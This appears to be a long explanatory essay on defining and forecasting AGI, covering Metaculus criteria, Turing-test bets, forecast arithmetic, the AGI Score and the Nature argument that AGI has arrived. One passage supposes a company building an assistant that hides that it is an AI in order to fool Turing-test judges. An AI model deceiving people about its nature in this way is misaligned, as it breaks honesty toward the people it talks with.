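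The SAT has the best evidence of the three. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, and the 75th percentile in 2016 was 600. Outsiders can't check whether GPT-4 met the original limit on SAT exams in the training data, because OpenAI did not disclose that data.

Crediting GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schema test looks like a mistake. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and at most 78% on WinoGrande, the harder set that the question suggests. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. The much stronger models of 2026 can probably reach 90%.

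The Turing test is harder to assess because the Loebner Prize no longer exists. This annual contest gave a bronze medal to the year's best chatbot and reserved silver for a program that could fool its judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 essay, reconstructs the rules from archived pages. Four judges took part in four rounds, each questioning one program and one person for 25 minutes per round. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver.

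The essay points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by bad luck. If each of the four judges ends up guessing, the chance that at least two of them choose the program is

1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16 ≈ 69%

A program that nobody could tell from a person would therefore miss the medal in about three contests out of ten. "Reliably" passing such a test has no clear meaning unless a program has to do it over many contests.

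Jones and Bergen's games resemble this format, and GPT-5 won 59% of those that lasted fifteen minutes. It would win silver about 81% of the time against four judges who were as easy to fool as the judges in those games. But the Loebner judges were experts and had ten more minutes, and GPT-4.5 itself played only five-minute games. Mollick's claim is plausible, but nobody has run the test that the question describes.

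The remaining task is Montezuma's Revenge. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans*, an early OpenAI program typically found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally found all of them. But OpenAI had trained that program specifically for such games, and it couldn't have discussed an SAT problem or anything else, so it doesn't satisfy the unified-system clause.

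Taken literally, Mollick's count doesn't show that a single system meets the whole list, since it credits three different models with one item each. This matters less because newer models can generally do what older ones could. But GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test only while playing a persona, and no one asked it to sit an exam or play Atari in that role. To satisfy the whole list, a single system has to hide its abilities from the Turing test judge and display them on the other items.

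On the stricter list, the MMLU average is no longer an obstacle, since OpenAI's o1 model exceeded 90% in 2024. AI companies have mostly moved on from APPS to other programming tests, so a system might meet that condition without anyone reporting it. The two-hour Turing test goes well beyond Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute text conversations.

Unlike the other requirements, building the model car requires a body. A robot that reliably packs parts in boxes has shown only a small part of the ability needed. It would also have to follow a printed manual, recognise many small pieces, fit them together in the right order and notice when something had gone wrong. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the definition too strict for this reason. Robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so a system might do remote office work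 or help with scientific research long before it could build the car.

The same review also considers the definition too lenient. None of its items takes very long or requires original scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The creator of a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, has a similar worry that a rigid model could meet every criterion but be unable to develop new abilities for itself. The definition could be both too strict and too lenient, since the model car may not be necessary for AGI and the four items together may not be sufficient.

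### Forecasts that receded as models improved

At first the predicted dates quickly became earlier. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the community had predicted in early 2020. According to 80,000 Hours, the median for the stricter question was 50 years away in 2020, but by early 2025 it had moved up to about 2031.

Both medians then began to move later. Around New Year 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was December 2026. It had moved to May 2027 by July 2025 and to June 2028 by June 2026, slipping by about as much time as had passed. Later in 2026 the trend reversed, and the medians were September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stricter one. The dates in brackets below mark the middle half of each forecast, where available.

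| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Year 2025 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | about 2031 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | Aug 2027 (Mar 2026 – Mar 2031) | Oct 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | Apr 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – June 2041) |
| Later in 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

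Models improved more than most people had expected during the retreat up to June 2026, so disappointment with AI seems a poor explanation for it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers had underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

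A simpler explanation is that time passed. Suppose the New Year 2025 forecast was exactly right. By June 2026, roughly 40% of its probability lay on dates that had already passed without any system qualifying. The new median divides the remaining 60% in half, so it falls at the 70th percentile of the original forecast, in early 2029. A forecaster who had learned nothing about AI in those eighteen months, except that no system had yet qualified, should therefore have moved the median from December 2026 to early 2029.

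The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, which is earlier. Forecasters seem to have become slightly more optimistic about the remaining years even as their median date moved later. The calculation is rough, because the people who forecast change over time, some leave old predictions in place, and the question can resolve to a date in the past. But it does show that a median moving later is not evidence that anyone thought AI was slowing down.

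### Why the weaker question stayed open

The calculation assumes, without explaining why, that no system qualified. In 2023 *On the Loebner Silver Prize* identified the Turing test as the hardest item because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it, while an exam's questions are fixed. The essay noted that forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024, which its author found hard to imagine. Three years later, Mollick thought that the Turing test had been passed and only the Atari game remained.

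The organisers of the Loebner Prize discontinued it after the 2019 contest, which used a new format without judges, so Metaculus can't use the prize to date the arrival of AGI. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) nevertheless opened in September of that year, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month later. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%.

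AI companies have little reason to stage the contest themselves. Their assistants say that they are AI when asked and refuse certain requests, and a judge could use either behavior to identify them within a minute. A company would have to build a version that conceals that it is an AI. It would gain little beyond resolving a forecasting question, and it might well get bad publicity about deceptive machines.

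Montezuma's Revenge has a similar problem. Early researchers cared about the game because it exposed a weakness in the learning methods of the time. A company that sells a programming assistant gains nothing from teaching it to explore 24 rooms in under 100 hours, so a lack of published attempts is little evidence of whether its model could do so. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it specifically because of the game and the unified-system clause, so the bet was as much about the wording of the criteria as about the progress of AI.

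Developers could also resolve the question by declaring that their system meets the specific criteria on the list. A general announcement that AGI has arrived, such as those from the leaders of Nvidia and OpenAI in September 2026, isn't enough.

Some forecasters may not be answering the question as written. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that meets the stricter list. This could be because medians from different groups don't add up exactly, or because a superintelligence without a robot body might be unable to assemble a model Ferrari, as the stricter list requires. But it seems at least as likely that many forecasters have a general idea of AGI in mind and pay little attention to the criteria.

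The choice of forecasters also matters. 80,000 Hours compares several groups that answered questions based on the stricter definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so the gap reflects when the forecasts were made as well as who made them. Still, using a precise definition evidently did little to bring the estimates closer together.

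### The arithmetic of a list

Even when every item on a list is likely, the whole list may not be. Suppose that each of four criteria has a 90% chance of being met by a certain date, and that the four are independent, so that success on one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all four are met is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

With ten such criteria, the probability of meeting all of them would be 35%. Each of four criteria would need a probability of about 97% for the full list to reach 90%.

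The effect on a median date is stronger. If each of the four items independently has an even chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The median date for the whole list is when each item has an 84% chance of having been met, because 0.84⁴ is about one half. A forecaster who expects each ability around 2030 should therefore expect the list to be complete some years later.

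Real criteria are not independent, however. Better models tend to improve at many things together, so a world in which AI passes one test is more likely to be a world in which it passes the others. To see how much this matters, imagine that progress will be fast with probability 80% and slow with probability 20%. If it is fast, each item has a 98% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 58% chance. Every item still has an overall probability of 90%:

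0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90

But the chance of meeting all four is now higher:

0.8 × 0.98⁴ + 0.2 × 0.58⁴ ≈ 0.74 + 0.02 = 76%

If the four items always succeeded or failed together, the whole list would have the same 90% chance as each item. If each item instead failed in a different 10% of possible futures, at least one would fail in 40% of them, and the list would have a 60% chance. This could happen if companies had to choose which abilities to develop and neglected one. Four probabilities of 90% are therefore compatible with any probability from 60% to 90% for the whole list.

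However closely the items on a list are correlated, the whole list can't be more likely to be met than its least likely item. Suppose that three items are 99% likely and the fourth is only 40% likely, perhaps because nobody intends to try it. The whole list is then at most 40% likely. Montezuma's Revenge may have this effect on the weaker question, and the model car on the stricter one.

If each of the four criteria independently had a 90% chance of being met, requiring any three instead of all four would raise the overall chance from 66% to 95%. By Mollick's count, weakly general AI would then have arrived with GPT-4.5, if we set aside the requirement that a single system meet the criteria. Whether three criteria *should* be enough depends on what AGI means, which can't be settled by forecasting.

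### Bets on a Turing test alone

Other forecasts avoid the joint probability problem by relying on a single demanding test. The best known is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *By 2029 no computer – or "machine intelligence" – will have passed the Turing Test*, Kapor bets that the title's prediction is right and Kurzweil bets that it is wrong. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

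*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, a total of 24 hours. Everyone interviewed may invent a life story. The humans must be ordinary people by the standards of 2001, without neural implants, genetic enhancement or a computer to help them.

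To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the foils. Kurzweil's rules treat a pass as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, without requiring the computer to take an exam, play a video game or assemble a model car.

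A computer indistinguishable from a person would be as likely as any human foil to finish in the top half of the ranking. It would therefore meet the ranking condition only about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. The rules call for at least three trials in each session but don't say how many the computer must pass.

Barnett has turned this bet into a Metaculus question and written a separate one about a harder test. In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The median forecast for the harder test, in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was then May 2029. That implies only a little over a 50% chance before 2030, so forecasters apparently expected Kurzweil's test to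 be considerably easier. One possible reason is that his rules don't require the judges to be experts or to try hard to expose the machine. The difference could also come from who answered, since 525 people responded to the question about the bet and only 175 to the other.

In the same month, the median for Barnett's four-item list was October 2033, more than four years later than the median for his adversarial test. Both questions include a difficult Turing test, and models had already done well on exams like MMLU, so the model car task probably accounts for much of the gap.

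Another Manifold market goes further and uses the hard Turing test as the definition of AGI. Manifold's *AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]* resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial test, and it refers traders to Barnett's question and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet for suitable rules. Manifold uses this market for the "Big Clock" on its AI page. If an AI passed such a test in 2029 but couldn't assemble a model Ferrari until 2033, the clock would date AGI to 2029 and Barnett's list would date it to 2033 at the earliest.

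## The AGI Score, a checklist of human abilities

Metaculus's question writers picked their own criteria, and nobody has shown that assembling a model Ferrari, passing an exam and solving some programming problems amount to general intelligence. In October 2025, 33 researchers published a much longer list, based on psychologists' research into human abilities, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning breadth and depth of ability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and his co-authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of companies' claims about language models.

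The group scores an AI system from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The score leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, since the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

### How the score works

The list follows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which three psychologists developed from the statistics of test results. When many people take many tests, some scores rise and fall together. For example, people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be good at repeating a list of words, which suggests that both tasks draw on the same ability. Factor analysis is the mathematical method for finding these groups of related scores. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities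 at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each. They divided each domain into narrower abilities, mostly worth between 1 and 4 points, and described tasks for testing them. For instance, a system earns the 2 points for science by getting the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit.

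The group specified tasks rather than one fixed set of questions, partly because companies sometimes train their models on questions very similar to those in well-known tests. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time, and should also try rephrased questions. But two graders may arrive at different scores.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5, domain by domain

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
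|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | finding rules (2), adapting when rules change (1) |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | images and video (3), sounds (2), combinations of the two (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | made-up facts (4), fluency (2) |
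| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | perception (2), reasoning (2), generating images and video (1), scanning (1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds (1), conversation (1), rhythm (1), musical judgment (1) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | seven of ten timed tasks (7) |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Just over half of GPT-5's points come from the first three domains, where training on vast amounts of text helps most. At least 18 of the 43 points it lost involve images or sound, as do some of the seven it lost for speed.

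Even some of the points lost in reasoning seem to be due to poor vision. The test for finding rules uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which one shape is missing from a patterned grid. Graders present the puzzles once as pictures and once in words, and each version is worth 2 points. GPT-5 scored 2 of the 4 points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models do worse than most people when they see the pictures but better than most when they read descriptions of the same puzzles. Khoja is also one of the AGI Score's 33 authors. The article also mentions an engineer who enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse on them, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

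A system can score zero for a narrow ability that it partly has. To earn any points for visual reasoning, a system must exceed 80% on each of five tests. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of one of them, SPACE, where people average 88.9%. It missed the pass mark for avoiding made-up facts by much more. To pass, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a quiz on obscure facts, and GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%.

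Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. Graders give the system something to learn, such as a limerick, a phone number, a 3,000-word story or a cipher with a name. After what the paper calls 48 hours' worth of experiences, they ask about it in a new session, with internet search and other outside tools turned off. The new session matters because a model can easily repeat a limerick that is still in its context window.

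This resembles the return visit that would have exposed the forgetful Halden. GPT-5 is a real example of the same conflict, since it passed Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute Turing test but scored zero here.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but a year later Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only the original two scores. Some of the zeros are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for adapting when rules change, which the paper links to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve such games. That item is worth only one point, however, and the AGI Society noted in September 2026 that nobody had directly tested Astra on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The 57% is therefore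 a score for GPT-5 and doesn't measure how close the models of 2026 are to AGI.

### Why a strong domain can hide a weak one

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. Improving the fuel pump won't help if a piston is broken. Similarly, a system that can't retain what it learns has to be told everything again in each session, however well it reasons.

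The best argument for testing every domain is that users may not notice such a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. Their main example involves the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Suppose a programmer has spent a week on a project with a model that remembers nothing between sessions. If the programmer's software pastes the whole project and the earlier discussions into each new session, the model can answer as though it remembered the week, although it is rereading the material each time. This takes a lot of computation as the material grows, too much material can overload the model's attention, and the method eventually fails on work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

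Internet search can hide a weakness in a similar way. A model that often makes up facts may look reliable when it can search for the correct ones, but a search engine can't supply what a user told the model last month unless somebody has stored that separately.

One could reply that people also keep diaries and look things up, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. If a system with good notes could recall everything a colleague would, it's not obvious why the method should matter. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good practical answer: current workarounds fail when tasks get long enough. But that is a reason to test systems over longer periods, and it would no longer apply if a workaround ever succeeded for months. They would then have to argue that memory must be internal to count, much as Block argued that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on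 the answers themselves.

### Averages and weak links

The AGI Score is a sum, which fits poorly with the engine comparison. A system that was perfect in nine domains and remembered nothing would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, saying the system would suffer from a form of "amnesia" and the total could mislead. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total.

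The score is a sum that reaches 100% only if every part is perfect, so the group's definition of AGI requires a model to meet every criterion. Below 100%, the score works like an average, and points in one domain make up for missing points in another. A model can therefore pass a lower threshold without meeting every criterion. Khoja and Hiscott's article forecasts when a company will release a model that scores above 95%, and Khoja puts the chance at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. A model that constantly made up facts but was perfect in everything else would pass that threshold with a score of 96%.

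Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. They think only memory storage needs a breakthrough, one on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024. In a later note to the article, Khoja was more confident in the forecast because of newer models. As with the Metaculus lists, a perfect score can be no more likely than its least likely item, which here is probably memory.

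Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that takes more account of weak domains. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, the generalized mean is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. For very large negative values of p, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% in the version of the scores Fourati used.

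The new measure does show how much a weak domain can matter. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose score for memory storage rises from 0 to 30%, with nothing else changed. The ordinary average rises only from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%.

But the 24% is less meaningful than it looks. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the number chosen. A number a thousand times smaller would halve GPT-5's geometric mean, to 8%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support for the 24%, because percentages on different tests don't measure the same thing and can easily be close by chance.

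Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and zero for memory storage would gain 9 points from speed, though most people would probably consider memory more important to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that equal weights prioritize breadth and that nobody knows how important each ability is in a machine. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

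The choice of weights considerably affects GPT-5's score. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, it would score about 66%. The weights do not affect whether a system is AGI, however, because reaching 100% requires full marks in every domain under any weighting. Reynolds's objection therefore weakens the claim that GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI much more than it weakens the definition.

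### Human tests for machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because human abilities tend to be correlated. A person who excelled at mathematics but couldn't form new memories would be a rare medical case, but GPT-5 has that profile. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory can help researchers choose a varied set of tests, but points out that this doesn't show that AI systems' abilities are structured like ours.

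The same paper warns that a human test may not measure in a machine what it measures in a person. It describes research that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and compared that ranking with how the models behaved in related tasks. The two rankings didn't match, and models that scored as more sexist or racist on the tests tended to behave less so in the tasks. This is a smaller problem for tests of ability, because a model can more easily misreport an attitude than fake the solution to a puzzle. But it shows that a test's record with people isn't enough to establish that the test works for machines.

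Hendrycks and colleagues use human tests because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also agree that abilities found together in people may not occur together in machines. Tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict how well people do on other tests, but the group gives reasoning no extra weight because the same may not be true of AI.

If abilities aren't correlated in machines, it is more important to test each one separately and harder to know whether the list is complete. IQ tests are meant to distinguish people from one another, so their designers had no reason to include abilities that nearly everyone has, and a machine might lack one of those. Hendrycks and colleagues add some items of this kind, such as whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf of bread, but psychology offers less guidance on which others to include.

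Using an established theory makes it harder to adjust the list to suit a desired verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the group for this, since its members can't simply rewrite the theory's domains. But they still had to decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the results, and each decision affects the score.

Another objection is that most people would fail. To get full marks on Raven's matrices, a system must reach the 90th percentile of a human population, which nine in ten people by definition do not. Full marks also require competition-level geometry, multivariable calculus and a good sense of rhythm. The visual domain includes making a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which nobody can do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people usually need tools for this, but they consider turning an idea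 into a new image a critical part of general intelligence today.

They reply that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested ability, not just someone with a college degree. This is a much higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests. The definition is consistent, but under it a system could equal most well-educated adults in every domain and still not count as AGI. Other researchers go further and argue that AGI shouldn't have to meet every criterion, because no human does.

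### Levels instead of a pass mark

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a framework that grades a system's performance and generality separately instead of setting a single pass mark. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the framework to the standard levels of driving automation, which also describe degrees of self-driving ability.

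The framework has six levels of performance, starting from 0 for no AI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the thresholds for general systems. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AI systems below the Competent level are "Emerging" AGI, and the framework put the chatbots of 2024 in this group. A narrow system can rank much higher. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is a Virtuoso but can only play Go.

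Two people who disagree over whether a chatbot is AGI might agree that it is Emerging AGI but not yet Competent AGI. The grades also show progress that a yes-or-no answer would miss. But someone who needs a yes or no, such as a forecaster or a court, still has to decide which level counts as AGI.

The framework is also vague about breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of its table in which a general system can do a "wide range" of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Halden might qualify as Competent if doing well on most tasks is enough, but it might not qualify as general at all if learning a skill means still having it next week. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the framework for treating systems as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. Todd, in *Do we already have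 AGI?*, presents the ten domains of the AGI Score as a way to replace "wide range" with a definite list.

The two proposals also differ on workarounds. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Levels of AGI judges what a system can do, not how it does it. A system that recalled last week's work by consulting its own notes could therefore get credit for remembering, if it did so reliably.

Google DeepMind has since moved closer to using a list of criteria. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents Levels of AGI as a first step and adds a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities an AGI should be able to match. It criticises existing efforts for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. The second criticism applies to the AGI Score, because Hendrycks and colleagues used human results for some individual tests but published no score for a person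 who took all of them. Giving the whole set to a few hundred well-educated adults would show how far below 100% they usually fall.

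## The Nature argument that AGI need not meet every criterion

Most well-educated adults would fall short of 100% on the AGI Score, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. In February 2026 four researchers argued from facts like this one that AGI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, published their case as a comment in the journal Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They answered that by reasonable standards, current language models do. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who helped run the GPT-4.5 experiment.)

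### Breadth and depth without perfection

Chen and colleagues start from the informal idea that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Duraisamy (2026) in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they warn that the phrase leaves unclear which human is meant. If it means a composite of the best experts in every field, no actual person qualifies.

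They ask instead for sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains. To decide how much is sufficient, they compare a system with clear cases such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate. They call any exact threshold arbitrary. They see no "bright line" between the clear cases, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the comment by the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

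In the Nature argument, as Erika Johnson summarizes it in an article for UC San Diego, AGI need not be perfect, since we don't expect every physicist to match Einstein. It also need not cover every task, work the way a human brain does, or exceed human ability.

Chen and colleagues also don't rely on a single decisive test. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. We judge by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and we grow more confident as the evidence accumulates. They sort the evidence about machines into three tiers of rising difficulty:

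- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% belongs here.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They credited the models of early 2026 with the first two levels. They don't require the superhuman level, because hardly any person reaches it.

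### The objections they answer

Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) counts ten objections that Chen and colleagues answer. The best known is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved new, unpublished problems in mathematics. Since February, AI systems have solved much harder ones, which strengthens this reply.

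Another objection is that models have no internal picture of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This makes the question testable, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a model can predict correctly without understanding.

Some critics hold that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he could communicate only through text and synthesized speech. Two commenters on Daily Nous thought this reply was too hasty. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for bodily skills as an "anthropocentric bias". Will Conner thought the serious version of the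 objection was that an intelligent system has to act, see what happens and adjust. Hawking could do that, but many language models now can too. As Duraisamy points out, they write code, run it and correct it based on the results.

Chen and colleagues concede that models don't set their own goals, and compare them to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. A commenter on the philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026) objects that a general intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing, because in a new situation nobody has specified the task. But a good enough oracle could answer that question too. A short program that kept asking the oracle what to do next, and then did it, would turn the oracle into an agent. Lacking goals therefore seems a smaller gap than lacking knowledge or the ability to reason.

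The reply about made-up facts is weaker. Chen and colleagues say that people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. This shows that an intelligent being can make mistakes, but not that models make them as people do. A philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer are doubtful. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models remained confident.

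### What follows if nobody meets every item

The central argument begins with people:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual person meets every item on a full list of human intellectual abilities.
3. So meeting every item is not necessary for general intelligence.

This is valid, but it shows only that a machine may fail some items and still qualify. To conclude that current models do qualify, Chen and colleagues need two more premises:

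4. Evidence that justifies calling a person generally intelligent also justifies calling a machine generally intelligent.
5. Current language models supply that much evidence.
6. So we are justified in calling them generally intelligent.

Some people, such as Alison Gopnik, deny that humans have general intelligence at all, and so would reject the argument from the start. Chen and colleagues call this view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that humans satisfy no formal notion of generality and differ so much from one another that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. If that is right, people are a poor standard for AGI, which weakens a list based on human abilities as much as it weakens Chen and colleagues' argument.

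A supporter of the AGI Score could more easily reply that the argument is about general intelligence, and that "AGI" might name something more demanding. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from one term to the other when many people use "AGI" almost interchangeably with "superintelligence". Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person. They could agree that ordinary people are generally intelligent without meeting every item, and still require every item for AGI. The two sides would then disagree only about which standard should be called AGI.

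The argument also proves less than it may seem to. Consider three imaginary people and four abilities:

| | Writing proofs | Drawing | Keeping a rhythm | Remembering last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Boris | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Carla | yes | yes | no | yes |

Amina, Boris and Carla each lack at least one of the four abilities, so if they are generally intelligent, general intelligence can't require all four. But all three can remember last week, and the example doesn't show that a system could be generally intelligent without that ability. Every person can fail some item on a list even if there are other items that nobody fails. The argument is therefore a reason to overlook a machine's inability to draw or write proofs, but not a gap that no healthy adult has.

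GPT-5 had such a gap, since it scored zero for storing long-term memories. To discount it, Chen and colleagues would need a different argument, such as one based on people whose brain injuries stop them from forming lasting memories. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think such memory loss rules out general intelligence. The comparison is good because a model, like such a patient, keeps what it learned before a certain date and loses most of what comes after.

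But these patients usually need a lot of help and can't do most jobs, so they would have trouble meeting the informal standard of doing almost everything a human can do. We may call them intelligent because of the many abilities they retain, or because they belong to a species whose members normally have the ability they lack. The second reason doesn't extend to machines. Also, a blind person, a paralysed person and a person with amnesia can each be highly intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a system with all three limitations and several more would be.

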